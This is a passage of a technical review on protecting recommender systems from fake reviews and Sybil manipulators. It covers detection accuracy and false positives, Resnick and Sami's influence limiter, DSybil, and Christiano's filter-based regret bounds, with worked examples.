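But the same study contains the best evidence for detecting manipulators by their behaviour. A simple check on the raw ratings, with no machine learning, could still detect the adapted profiles, scoring between 0.92 and 0.97 in all four tests of the adapted attack. The recommender's summary had discarded the information this check relied on. The damage was also uneven across datasets. It was severe on MovieLens, partial on ratings of musical instruments and smallest on a collection of DVD ratings.

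The attack evaded the detectors it was aimed at, and the check could have caught it. But a manipulator who knew about the check could presumably prepare for it too. *SemanticShield* (2025) uses a small language model to judge whether a user's choices make sense together, given what the items are. It reports strong generalisation across several representative kinds of attack, which is a real improvement on detectors that recognise only the attacks in their training data. However, attacks that are representative today may not include one designed to evade the new detector.

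Experiments like these cannot show how often real manipulators adapt so well, and evidence from the market is thinner. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) finds that fake-review brokers have kept up with stronger detection by becoming more sophisticated. That fits the arms-race account, though the trade could have survived for other reasons.

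### Honest users who get removed

Each detector misses some fakes and flags some innocent people, and the share of innocent people among those it flags depends heavily on how common fakes are. Suppose a site used the 95%-accurate classifier described above, and 11% of its reviews were fake, as Trustpilot found in 2025. Out of 1,000 reviews, the classifier would flag about 105 of the 110 fakes and 39 of the 890 genuine ones, so more than a quarter of the flagged reviews would be genuine. At the same rate, it would flag about 2.7 million genuine reviews out of 70 million total. If only 2% of reviews were fake, it would flag 19 fakes and 43 genuine reviews out of 1,000, so most of the flagged reviews would be genuine.

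Swarup and colleagues' raw-ratings check has the same difficulty. Its average precision, roughly the share of flagged profiles that are truly fake, averaged over different thresholds, was only 0.50 to 0.57. Fakes made up about 5% of the MovieLens test profiles, so this is around ten times better than chance, but a platform that automatically removed flagged users would still remove many innocent ones. Human investigators can correct such mistakes, but the experiments above suggest that they will also make many of their own if they judge by wording alone.

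Real platforms do not publish their error rates in a form that outsiders can check. The closest evidence on whom the errors harm comes from a count of disappearing Google reviews by Reviewflowz, a company that sells review-management software. The company collected nearly 4.9 million reviews of about 9,000 businesses in the United States and Europe and checked them every day for two weeks in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*). About 2% of new reviews vanished within a week. One-star reviews, reviews by people posting for the first time, and reviews of businesses with near-perfect ratings were the most likely to vanish.

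This is a count of deletions, whether or not they were mistakes, and it may include reviews that their authors withdrew. All three groups could contain more fakes than average. In the Which? investigation, 91% of the five-star ratings for a business with a 4.9-star score came from people who had reviewed nothing else, so it makes sense to be suspicious of newcomers. But honest reviewers start as newcomers too, and an angry customer who opens an account to complain about a dangerous electrician looks much like someone hired by a rival to post a bad review. If a platform makes mistakes, they probably affect honest newcomers disproportionately.

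Removals can also come all at once. Six brands in the Reviewflowz sample (four American pest-control chains and two Spanish gyms) accounted for about a third of all deletions. A purge like that could delete an honest branch's genuine reviews along with the fakes.

Detecting manipulators by their behavior also threatens privacy, because it gives a platform an ongoing reason to collect more data about everyone, including the honest majority. In *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, Lam and Riedl pointed out that reviewers often want to stay anonymous while readers want to know whom to believe. They suspected that a system that keeps less data on its users might be easier to attack, but left open whether attacks would also become harder to detect.

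### Do the designers have to lose?

The premises support only part of Christiano's conclusion. If a manipulator looks exactly like an honest user in everything a platform records, no detector will find them, and nothing about cues rules this out. Good results so far therefore don't guarantee good results next year. But the premises don't show that designers should expect to lose, because the second premise, that manipulators can imitate honest users, ignores the resources this takes.

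Defenders have some advantages. An attacker must match honest users on everything the platform stores, including features its engineers have not yet thought to use, and the platform can apply a new test to old accounts. Some cues are also hard to fake. Good prose is now easy to produce, but a verified purchase requires buying the product, and links to real people take time to acquire. If an attacker must look honest for years before each lie, the lie may no longer be worth the effort.

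The attackers' main advantage is moving second. They need to find only one gap, and they keep whatever they earn before the platform closes it. AI also makes some kinds of imitation much easier, and if the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues forecast arrive, a long and varied account history may become easy to fake too.

The record so far looks more like a stalemate than a defeat for detection. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 study for the British government which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were probably fake. People still use reviews, though, and the platforms still catch fakes in enormous numbers. Not every surviving fake is a failure of detection, and a better classifier would not help a platform that sees the problem and does little about it. The business in the Which? investigation kept its near-perfect score even though it already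 carried a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour. According to Osborne, Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews remain, though it has made no finding against the company.

"No reason to expect" is therefore too strong. There is reason to expect designers to keep up with manipulators when looking honest costs more than lying earns, as it may for many small businesses tempted to buy a few good ratings. That reason weakens as the stakes rise, and is weakest against an attacker who cares more about doing harm than about profit.

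## How can a system cap each user's influence without knowing who is honest?

Under Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, an account gains influence only by making predictions more accurate. The system therefore doesn't have to judge an account before using its ratings, as it would with a detector. Imitating honest users' wording or account history doesn't increase an attacker's influence, so attackers have no reason to do it.

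### How the influence limiter works

The method makes predictions for one person, called the target, or for a group of people who all get the same recommendations. A prediction is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much the target will like an item. Each rater has a balance, which starts at c/n. The operator chooses both numbers: n is how many fake accounts the system should withstand, and c is the most damage the operator will accept from all of them together. For each item, the system does the following:

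1. It takes ratings in the order they arrive and adjusts the prediction after each one.
2. It limits each adjustment so that, even if the rating is as misleading as possible, the prediction's error grows by no more than the rater's balance.
3. Once the target has rated the item, it works out how much each rating reduced or increased the error at the time.
4. It adds each reduction to the rater's balance and subtracts each increase.

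Resnick and Sami took the idea partly from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events and the price serves as a forecast. Traders make money by moving the price towards the truth. Raters in the influence limiter earn influence instead of money.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the error be the distance between the prediction and the target's verdict, which is 1 for "liked" and 0 for "disliked". Moving a prediction by 0.1 then changes the error by 0.1, so an account can move a prediction by at most its balance. With c = 1 and n = 10, every account starts with a balance of 0.1. The table shows an account used to rate three items honestly and then lie about a fourth, with each rating moving the prediction as far as the balance allows.

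| Item | Balance before | Prediction before and after the rating | Target's verdict | Change in error | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | liked | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.7 | liked | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.1 | disliked | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 → 1.0 | disliked | +0.8 | 0 |

The lie does serious harm by turning a fairly confident warning into a certain recommendation. But the account's honest ratings had already reduced the error by 0.7, so its net damage over the four items is 0.1, equal to its starting allowance. Its balance is now zero, so it cannot change another prediction.

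The same calculation works for any sequence of ratings. An account's balance always equals c/n plus the error the account has removed minus the error it has added, and step 2 stops the balance from falling below zero. The error added can therefore exceed the error removed by at most c/n, so an attacker with n accounts can do at most c net damage in total. Resnick and Sami call a system with this property (n, c)-robust. The system must settle one item before an account rates the next, because otherwise the account could risk the same balance on many items at once.

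Two accounts can't get around the limit by having one do harm so that the other earns credit for repairing it, because this only moves credit between them. Suppose both start with 0.1 credit and the target will like the item. One account lowers the prediction from 0.5 to 0.4, and its partner raises it back to 0.5. The first account now has no credit and its partner has 0.2, which is the same total they started with.

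An attacker could also abandon an account that has used up its allowance and open a new one. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls this whitewashing. Each new account brings a fresh allowance of c/n, so the operator must choose an n that covers every fake account the attacker will ever open, not only those active at one time.

### What honest raters lose

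Resnick and Sami point out that a recommender that ignored every rating would be perfectly secure but useless. To be secure, the influence limiter must discard some of the information each honest newcomer provides.

If the prediction for each item starts at 0.5, an honest rater who is always right could remove 0.5 of error with each rating if there were no cap. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the rater's balance starts at 0.001 and doubles with every item. The cap limits the rater for nine items and loses about 4.0 of error reduction in total. If n is a million, it limits the rater for 19 items and loses about 9.0. A less reliable rater takes longer to build up a balance, but also has less to contribute on each item.

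Resnick and Sami (2007) proved that the total loss from any genuine rater is at most of order log(n/c). With c = 1, the natural logarithm is 6.9 for n = 1,000 fakes and 13.8 for a million, so protecting against a thousand times as many fakes only about doubles this bound.

This is a minor drawback on a site where people rate hundreds of items, but a serious one where they rate five, because most raters will leave before they have much influence. A rater's balance can rise only through items that the target also rates, and in 2008 Resnick and Sami still listed safely pooling evidence from several targets as future work.

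Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that every (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The influence limiter's worst-case loss is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Suppose n fake accounts each toss a coin to decide whether to praise or criticise each item. About half are right about the first item, a quarter are right about the first two, and roughly n/2ᵗ still have a perfect record after t items. A thousand fakes will probably include one that is right ten times in a row, and a million one that is right twenty times. A perfect record that short therefore cannot distinguish an expert from a lucky guesser. If the system trusted such records, it would give influence to more lucky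 guessers than its damage limit allows, so it has to limit the expert's influence too.

Since log(n/c) grows without limit as n increases, a recommender built to withstand any number of fake accounts would have to discard all the information from honest raters. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can be robust in their sense against an attacker with unlimited accounts.

### Damage that a balance does not record

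The guarantee covers only immediate damage, meaning the change in error when each rating is made. A false rating can also do harm later by changing how the system interprets other people's ratings. For example, fake accounts could make it look as though people with Beth's taste dislike whatever the target likes. When Beth then praises a good item, the system lowers its prediction for the target and attributes the resulting error to Beth.

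Traders in a prediction market can do something similar by misleading later traders and profiting from their mistakes, but this is difficult. Resnick and Sami consider the threat more serious in recommenders, which typically apply a well-known algorithm to the ratings, so an attacker can easily work out how a rating will affect later predictions. They left protection against this attack as an open problem.

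Attackers can also take credit for improvements that would have happened without them. *DSybil*, a 2009 paper by Yu, Shi and colleagues, points out that fake accounts can rush to vote for an item that is bound to become popular. Suppose a fake account with a balance of 0.4 raises the prediction for an obvious hit from 0.5 to 0.9 before honest users get there. It gains 0.4 and then loses it by promoting a bad item, so its record shows no net damage. But honest users would have raised the hit's prediction anyway, so the fake account's only lasting effect is to make the bad item's prediction worse by 0.4. An attacker can repeat this for as long as there are obvious hits. The bound of c still limits immediate damage, but not how much worse off the target is than if the attacker had stayed away.

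### Giving credit only when help is needed

Yu and colleagues' own system, also called DSybil, removes the reward for voting for obvious hits. They designed it for sites such as Digg, where a story is either worth reading or not, and where readers want some good stories rather than a complete list. It makes recommendations to one user, whom they call Alice, and keeps a trust score for every account that votes. A vote always means "this is good", and every account starts with a trust of 0. With the settings that Yu and colleagues chose, the algorithm works like this:

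1. Add up the trust of each story's voters. If the total for any story is at least 1, the story is "overwhelming", and the system recommends any one of the overwhelming stories.
2. If no story is overwhelming, recommend one at random.
3. If Alice dislikes the story, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If she likes it and it came from a random pick, share 0.5 of new trust equally among those of its voters who had none, then double the trust of all its voters.
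5. If she likes it and it was overwhelming, change nothing.

Without step 5, fake accounts could vote for every good story until each had a trust of 1, and then each could make a bad story overwhelming with only its own vote. The number of bad recommendations would grow in proportion to the number of fakes. The same would happen if step 2 picked the story with the most trust instead of a random one.

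Step 5 lets fakes stop honest voters from earning trust by adding votes to a good story until its support is overwhelming. Yu and colleagues call this a choking attack. While it lasts, though, the fakes are helping Alice find good stories.

The limit on bad recommendations depends on three quantities:

- V, the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one story.
- p, the smallest share of good stories in any set from which Alice chooses.
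- D, the smallest number of honest users with Alice's taste whose votes together cover a large fraction f of the good stories, such as 60%. These users are her guides.

Each time Alice likes a randomly picked story that a guide voted for, the guide's trust doubles. The doubling stops once the guide's trust reaches 1, because that is enough to make a story overwhelming alone, and overwhelming stories earn no trust. Even if ten billion fakes vote for the same story and take nearly all the new trust, a guide needs at most about 36 doublings. A random pick is a story that a guide voted for with probability at least p·f. If half the stories are good (p = 0.5) and five guides cover 60% of those (f = 0.6), Alice can expect at most about 600 random picks in total (5 × 36 / 0.3).

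Overwhelming stories can also be bad, but each bad one destroys at least 0.5 units of trust. New trust appears only when Alice likes a random pick, and the amount is limited, so the attacker eventually runs out of trust. The expected number of bad recommendations is of order D log V when p and f are fixed. Yu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor under the same conditions.

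### Why unlimited fakes are possible here

DSybil sets no limit on how many fake accounts an attacker opens over time, but its guarantee requires that at most V of them vote on any one story. This assumption reconciles the guarantee with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result. When a guide votes for a story, at most V fakes can vote for it too. If they are guessing, about half of them will be wrong about the next story. New accounts cannot replace them, because they start with no record and no trust. The logarithm therefore depends on V, not on the total number of fakes. Without a limit on V, the guarantee would disappear, consistent with the impossibility result.

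To limit V on a site under heavy attack, Yu and colleagues suggest making each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on one story.

The assumptions about p and D keep the number of bad recommendations reasonable. Good stories have to be common enough for Alice to find some by chance before she trusts anybody, and a few people with her taste have to vote often enough to earn trust quickly. DSybil's guarantee also differs from the influence limiter's. The operator of an influence limiter can choose a small c but loses information by doing so, whereas DSybil's users must accept a number of bad recommendations that grows with log V. Both guarantees protect one target at a time, unlike Christiano's regret bounds, which hold for every honest set.

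To find out whether D is small in practice, Yu and colleagues used a year of votes from Digg, covering about 497,000 users, 36,000 stories and 45 million votes. They picked 1% of the users at random to represent people who share Alice's taste. Fewer than five of these users were enough to cover 60% of the stories. Covering that many would have taken about 240 if everyone had voted equally often. A small minority of people vote far more than the rest, but the result hardly changed when the researchers removed the 100 heaviest voters.

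They then supposed that Alice reads 20 stories a day, chosen from 100 good and 100 bad ones. Even with ten billion fake votes on a story, against an average of 1,239 honest ones, at most about 12% of what she reads would be bad. If the attack started after she had used the system for a day, the figure would be about 6%, and after a month about 4%. With no attack it was 1.3%, and picking stories at random would give 50%.

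The 12% comes from the proof, not from a simulated attack, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. But it relies on less certain assumptions about the data. Digg did not show negative votes, so Yu and colleagues treated all the real stories as good and added imaginary bad ones. They also chose guides at random, which assumes that people who share Alice's taste vote as often as everyone else. If her taste is unusual and none of the heavy voters share it, D could be much larger.

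DSybil's bound improves more when each honest user votes more than when there are more honest users. If each honest user casts twice as many votes over a lifetime, D tends to halve, and so does the bound. Doubling the number of honest users who vote in the same way only subtracts a little from the logarithm in the bound. DSybil therefore suits a site with loyal users better than one with many short-term users. It also does not yet handle ratings on a five-star scale, which rules out sites like Amazon.

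### Recommenders that correct themselves

Some recommenders limit the damage without keeping a record of how useful each rater has been. Yan and Van Roy studied one class of these, which they call linear. When a linear recommender is trained on honest and fake profiles together, its probabilities are a weighted average of those it would have learned from each kind alone. If manipulators supply a fraction α of the profiles, the honest part has weight 1 − α.

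As a new user rates items, the recommender shifts its weight towards whichever part predicted those ratings better. The fakes can slow this down only so much. Whatever ratings the user gives, the mixture assigns them at least 1 − α times the probability that the honest part alone would assign. Taking logarithms, as in the proof for multiplicative weights, limits the total distortion to ln(1/(1 − α)), however many items the user rates. After j ratings, the average distortion per prediction is therefore

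distortion ≤ (1/j) · ln(1/(1 − α))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a recommender predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without manipulation. If 10% of the profiles are fake, it will still be right at least 75% of the time on average, provided that users rate about 21 items before they get recommendations. The bound holds even when fakes outnumber honest profiles by a thousand to one, but users would then have to rate about 1,400 items to get the same guarantee. The bound assumes that new users' ratings follow the pattern the recommender would have learned from honest data.

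Nearest-neighbour recommenders, which rely on the past users most similar to the current one, do not always correct themselves in this way. Yan and Van Roy give an example in which manipulators copy every honest profile and fill in the missing ratings with false ones. A copy matches the current user's history as well as the original does, so the system never drops it in favour of the original. Every second prediction is wrong by a third of the scale, however many items the user has rated.

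They also tested the methods on ratings of 500 films by 5,000 Netflix users, adding fake profiles that promoted half of the films. For users with long histories, the fakes moved the nearest-neighbour predictions much further than those of a linear method and a method that behaves almost linearly with enough data. Without fakes, the two more robust methods were also more accurate for these users than the nearest-neighbour method.

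The guarantee covers the average over all the items a user rates. A merchant usually wants to promote one product, and a large distortion of that product's rating can have little effect on the average. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they offer no guarantee for individual products.

Jia and colleagues offer a guarantee that is closer to what a single user sees. Whatever ratings the fake users submit, at least r of the N items recommended to that user would have been recommended without them. Because r depends on the number of fake users, an operator who cannot limit that number cannot rely on the guarantee.

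## How can honest users do almost as well as if they had known each other?

If the honest users of a marketplace knew each other, they could pool their own reports and ignore everyone else's. Christiano's algorithm for expert advice does almost as well for every set of honest users at once, without knowing which users are honest. It does this by letting each expert withdraw from users whose reports count against that expert.

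### A slow version that already works

Suppose merchant A is the best choice for the honest set H. In rounds when manipulators falsely report high losses for A, their reports reduce the weight of the expert "recommend A". If that expert could skip exactly those rounds, the false reports would not affect its weight.

Nobody knows in advance which rounds to skip, but a learner can cover every possibility by making one copy of each expert for every possible group of users. Each copy gives advice only when the active user belongs to its group. One copy of "recommend A" therefore gives advice only when the active user is in H.

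This uses a technique known as specialists or sleeping experts, in which an expert is awake in the rounds when it gives advice and asleep in the others. While an expert sleeps, the learner assigns it the learner's own average loss for the round, so its share of the total weight doesn't change. The usual regret proof then shows that the learner does nearly as well as each copy over the rounds when that copy is awake. For H's copy, those are the honest users' rounds, so this bounds the regret of H.

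The difficulty is the number of copies. N users form 2ᴺ groups, so there are M·2ᴺ copies. The regret depends only on the logarithm of this number, log M + N log 2, which gives a reasonable bound of √(T(log M + N)). But the computing time depends on the number itself. With two experts and 100 users, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ copies, and a computer that updated a billion of them every second would need about 80 trillion years for one round.

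Christiano notes that an algebraic shortcut can simulate all the copies without listing them, but only by treating each user independently. That would rule out using knowledge of how users are related, such as who is friends with whom.

### Letting each expert learn whom to advise

In Christiano's 2016 paper, the learner keeps one copy of each expert and attaches a small algorithm, called the filter, that learns which users the expert should advise. This takes one number for each pair of expert and user, or 200 numbers in the example above.

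The number z(x,u) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far expert x is awake when user u is active. The paper's simplified algorithm, written in an equivalent form, is:

```
Start:  a(x) = 1/M         for every expert x
        z(x,u) = 1/2       for every expert x and user u

In each round:
  1. See the active user u.
  2. Set p(x) = a(x)·z(x,u) / (sum of a(y)·z(y,u) over all experts y).
  3. Follow expert x with probability p(x).
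  4. Read the reported loss ℓ(x) of every expert.
  5. Set avg = sum of p(x)·ℓ(x) over all experts.
  6. For every expert x:
        g(x)   = avg − ℓ(x)
        a(x)   ← a(x)·(1 + ε·z(x,u)·g(x))
        z(x,u) ← z(x,u)·(1 + δ·(1 − z(x,u))·g(x))
```

Here g(x) is the amount by which expert x beat the learner's average in this round. The update of a(x) is ordinary multiplicative weights slowed down by z: if z is 0, the weight does not move. The update of z(x,u) is multiplicative weights again, applied to a choice between advising u and abstaining. Advising costs the expert's own loss and abstaining costs the learner's average, so an expert that does well by u's reports advises u more. The learning rates are ε = √(log M / T) and δ = √(N / T). (The paper prints the underlying update rule with its sign reversed, which would reward experts for high losses.)

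This example has two experts, "recommend A" and "recommend B", and two users. Hana is honest and finds A good and B bad. Max works for merchant B and reports the opposite. Both rates are 0.5, far higher than a real system would use, to make the changes visible.

| Round | User | Chance of A | Reported loss of A and B | Weights of A and B afterwards | z for this user, A and B, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
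| 1 | Max | 50% | 1 and 0 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 2 | Hana | 44% | 0 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.57 and 0.45 |
| 3 | Max | 44% | 1 and 0 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.37 and 0.62 |

Although two of the three reports were lies, Hana's next recommendation has a 50% chance of being A. With pooling at the same learning rate, that chance would be 37%. Max would get A only 32% of the time, which harms nobody.

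If the two keep taking turns, Hana's chance of getting A passes 90% on her eighth visit, whereas under pooling it stays below 40%. Max's lies also have less effect over time. His report lowers A's weight by about 0.06 in round 1, but the same report lowers it by only about 0.015 in round 15, because by then "recommend A" is almost asleep when Max is active.

### Why no honest group can fall far behind

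The regret of H against an expert x is the sum of g(x) over H's rounds. The proof shows in two steps that this sum cannot be large.

**The rounds an expert chooses serve it nearly as well as the rounds of H.** In symbols, where zₜ is the value of z(x,u) for the user active in round t,

Σₜ zₜ·gₜ(x) ≥ Σ (rounds of H) gₜ(x) − O(√(TN))

For each user, the filter divides its weight between advising and abstaining over k rounds. Each share starts at one half and cannot exceed 1, so neither can more than double. By the usual multiplicative-weights argument, the filter then does at most (ln 2)/δ + δk, or about 1.7√k, worse than the better fixed choice. The relevant comparison is with always advising if the user belongs to H, and with never advising otherwise. Adding up N users gives about 1.7·N√k, which equals 1.7√(TN).

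**No expert can beat the learner by much while awake.** In symbols,

Σₜ zₜ·gₜ(x) ≤ O(√(T log M))

An expert's weight grows whenever it beats the learner while awake. But the weights always add up to 1 and each starts at 1/M, so no weight can grow by more than a factor of M. Taking logarithms bounds the left-hand side by (ln M)/ε + εT, which is 2√(T ln M) at the best choice of ε.

Together, the two inequalities imply that the regret of H is at most of order √(TN) + √(T log M). This matches the bound for the slow version but requires storing only M·N numbers instead of M·2ᴺ. A site with a million users and 10,000 experts would still need to store ten billion numbers, and Christiano left open whether an algorithm could store only about one number per user and one per expert.

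### Paying only for the manipulators

The simplified bound is only a modest improvement on learning alone. Each user's share of it is of order √k, compared with √(k log M) for a user who learns alone, so with 100 experts it is smaller by a factor of about two. The √(TN) term counts every user, honest or not, because the filter does not initially distinguish between them.

Christiano's dissertation has a filter that starts by advising everyone. For each user it keeps a running total D of how far the expert has fallen behind the learner on that user's reports, and it sets

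z = 1 − ηD/2, kept between 0 and 1

where η is the learning rate. Members of H now add nothing to the filter's cost, because the filter starts at the right answer for them. For a manipulator, z slides from 1 to 0 as D climbs from 0 to 2/η. The harm that gets through is the area of a triangle with base 2/η and height 1, which is 1/η. If n users are outside H, the regret of H is therefore at most of order

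ηT + (n + log M)/η

and the best choice of η makes this √(T(n + log M)).

The log M in the bound comes from finding a good expert, which happens once for the whole group, and the n comes from learning which users that expert should stop advising. The bound grows with the square root of T, as ordinary regret bounds do.

The best η depends on n, which the operator has to guess. A guess four times too high or too low raises the bound by only 25%. The full 2016 algorithm avoids guessing by running filters with many settings in parallel and learning which ones to trust.

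The table below compares the bounds for 10,000 users and 100 experts. It omits all constants, so only rough comparisons are meaningful. Each figure is the total regret of a typical honest user, whose loss on each decision is between 0 and 1. The pooling column shows the ordinary regret plus the most harm that lies could do if each manipulator files as many reports as an honest user.

| Manipulators | Decisions per user | Learning alone | Pooling all reports | Christiano's filter | H known in advance |
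|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.8 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 68 | 11 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 6.8 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 68 | 1,000 | 45 | 1.0 |

In the top row, the filter's guarantee is about twenty times better than learning alone and about five times worse than knowing H. It is worse than plain pooling because a hundred accounts with ten reports each can't do much to an average of 100,000 reports. But the harm under pooling grows in proportion to k, while the filter's bound grows only with √k, so the filter is better once users make more than about 65 decisions each. When manipulators are half of all users, the filter is better from the start.

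### Why extra reports do little for an attacker

The top row changes if the manipulators file more than their share. If each of the 100 accounts files 1,000 reports instead of ten, their 100,000 reports outnumber the 99,000 honest ones, and pooling can leave honest users with the maximum loss of 10. The filter's bound rises from 0.33 to 0.46.

Once an expert has stopped advising an account, further complaints from that account do not change the expert's weight. To do more damage, the account must first report that the expert is doing well, which restores some of the weight it took away. The influence limiter similarly requires an account to help before it can harm again.

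The bound still rises a little, because an account can keep alternating between praise and complaint. Suppose an expert's reported loss alternates between 1 above and 1 below the learner's. Its total loss matches the learner's after every two rounds, but its weight shrinks, because a rise and a fall multiply the weight by (1 + ε)(1 − ε), which is 1 − ε². Christiano calls this "volatility drag". With ε at 0.1, a thousand rounds would leave the expert with less than 1% of its weight. The remedy is a small penalty for advising, so that an expert stops advising users whose reports don't help it on balance.

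With the surcharge and a different filter, Christiano gets a bound that counts only the honest users' rounds, so flooding does not affect it. This filter starts with a prior probability θ that each user is honest, then updates it. Its penalty is log(1/θ) for each member of H and log(1/(1 − θ)) for everyone else. If θ is 0.99 and 1% of the 10,000 users are manipulators, the penalty is 0.01 for each honest user and 4.6 for each manipulator, or 560 in total. The bound is then 0.76 for ten decisions. This is more than twice the 0.33 in the table, and the extra protection is worth having only if manipulators file thousands of reports each.

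The prior-based filter also has a better bound when honest users are few. If 9,000 of the 10,000 users are manipulators, the filter that starts by trusting everyone has a bound of 30, which is useless because the loss over ten decisions can't exceed 10. With θ set to 0.1, the prior-based filter has a bound of 5.7, slightly better than the 6.8 for learning alone. Christiano points out that the gain has to be small because the other 9,000 users could consist of nine more groups of the same size, each with its own favourite expert, and every user would then have to find out which of the ten groups to follow.

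### When users report only on what they tried

So far, users have reported the loss of every expert, but a buyer normally knows only about the merchant they bought from. In the contextual bandit problem, each expert recommends an action, such as a merchant, based on what the learner can see about the current case. The learner picks one action and sees only that action's loss.

Partial feedback makes an unprotected learner easier to steer, because the learner soon stops testing actions that look bad. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that predict rewards from a weighted sum of features. It shows that an attacker can make such a learner choose any action the attacker wants in almost every round, while altering rewards or features by a total amount that grows only with the logarithm of T. That attacker can tamper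 with anyone's data, though, while a manipulator controls only their own reports.

Christiano extends the filter algorithm to this problem with a standard way to estimate losses. If the learner chose a merchant with probability q and saw a loss ℓ, it records an estimate of ℓ/q for that merchant and 0 for all the others. If a merchant has a true loss of 0.6 and a 10% chance of being chosen, the estimate is 6 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, so its average equals the true loss.

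The estimates are right on average, but individual ones vary widely, and a good expert can lose weight through noise alone. The algorithm caps very large estimates and gives each expert a small credit that grows roughly with the square of its estimate. This spreads the effect of the noise over all the experts instead of concentrating it on those whose advice the learner seldom follows.

With S actions to choose from, the regret of H is at most of order

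√(S·T·(log M + F))

where F is the cost of the filter, 560 in the example above. For ten merchants and ten decisions per user, this comes to about 2.4 for each honest user. A user learning alone would have a bound above 10, which promises nothing. At about 170 merchants, the collaborative bound passes 10 as well.

Theorem 16, which gives this bound, contains a slip. It requires only a filter that meets the weaker of the dissertation's two conditions (4.1), which allows the filter's error to build up in every round. The proof and the text that follows it need the stronger condition (4.2), which allows error to build up only to the extent that the expert was awake. The difference matters in practice because loss estimates can be enormous in this problem, and noise should not count against an expert in rounds where it gave no advice. The filter that starts by trusting everyone has only the weaker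 guarantee, so a designer has to use the prior-based filter.

### With many merchants, sharing may not help

The factor S in the bound is discouraging, because collaboration should let one buyer's bad experience protect the others. In 2016 Christiano expected something like this factor to be unavoidable without statistical assumptions. Theorem 17 of Christiano's dissertation confirms this by constructing a marketplace in which no algorithm can do well.

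Suppose there are 100 merchants and 10,000 users who each buy 50 times. For each merchant and user, a coin toss decides whether the merchant will treat that user well (a loss of 0) or badly (a loss of 1). If a user returns to a merchant they have already tried, the loss is 1.

1. Whatever the learner recommends, it expects to lose at least half a point per round. An untried merchant is a coin toss, and a repeat visit is a certain loss.
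2. Each user therefore loses about 25 points or more over 50 purchases.
3. Each user tries at most half of the merchants, so at least one merchant has never served at least half of the users.
4. For about half of those users, the coin for that merchant came up "treat well". Let H be this group, which has around 2,500 members.

Nobody in H ever tried that merchant, so in each of their rounds it would have given them a loss of 0. Regret adds up these losses round by round, with earlier purchases left as they were. The merchant's total loss for H is therefore 0, and the regret of H is about 25 points per member. However, a member who had kept buying there would have lost 1 on every visit after the first.

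The dissertation states the construction with a loss of 0 for repeat visits, which is another slip. With that value, the learner could send each user back to the same merchant repeatedly and lose almost nothing. The proof needs a loss of 1, which is the value used in its calculation of the learner's loss.

No one in this marketplace lies. The damage comes from merchants whose treatment of one customer reveals nothing about how they will treat the next, so customers have nothing useful to share. The members of H also have little in common except luck, and they can be identified only in hindsight. The theorem therefore rules out a strong guarantee that covers every possible H, but it leaves open how well people might do if their experiences are alike.

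### What shared experience makes possible

Awerbuch and Kleinberg assume that honest users are alike in this way and make up a constant fraction of all users. Their algorithm brings the average regret of honest users down to any small constant in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of a logarithm. Each user learns to choose either a good product or one other user to follow, who may also be following someone else. Christiano notes that this differs from pooling data across all similar users. Following one user can work because an honest user's experience is as useful to the others as their own.

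Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, worked out how much such an assumption helps against manipulators who coordinate. In their setting, honest users all have the same tastes, so their rewards vary randomly around the same averages. Fewer than a third of users are manipulators, who may know everything. The goal is to find a policy within ε of the best one with as few interactions per user as possible.

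If there is only one kind of situation to learn about, the method is simple:

1. Divide the users at random into as many groups as there are actions.
2. Give everyone in a group the same action every time.
3. Average each user's rewards.
4. Within each group, discard the most extreme averages and take the mean of the rest.
5. Choose the action whose group has the highest mean.

This takes about α/ε² interactions per user, where α is the fraction of manipulators. If α is 10% and ε is 0.05, that is about 40, ignoring constants. With more merchants, the site needs more users (about 4,600 for 100 merchants), but each user needs no more interactions. This result differs sharply from Theorem 17 because it assumes that a merchant's treatment of one honest user is evidence of how it will treat the next.

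When the best action depends on the context, such as what the user is searching for, the number of interactions each user needs is multiplied by the number of contexts or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. With 20 contexts and 100 actions, each user needs about 800 interactions, compared with 800,000 for a user learning alone. When there are more contexts than actions, a user may never be in the same context twice, so there is nothing to average for each user. Kwon and colleagues instead treat everything a user reports as one long, noisy list of numbers and apply a recent method for averaging such lists when some are false. If a few contexts account for most visits, the extra factor can disappear.

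They also proved that any method needs some minimum number of interactions. The proof compares two worlds. In the first, every action pays off half the time, and in the second, the best action does slightly better, by ε, for honest users. Manipulators in the second world can choose their reports so that the reports as a whole look just like those in the first. Over j tries, an honest user's record differs from a fair coin's by an amount of order ε√j, and the manipulators can mask this difference as long as it is smaller than their share α. Nobody can tell the worlds apart until each user has tried the action about α²/ε² times. With many contexts and actions, this number is again multiplied by the number of contexts or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. In the example, the minimum is about 80 interactions and their method uses 800, so there may be room for improvement.

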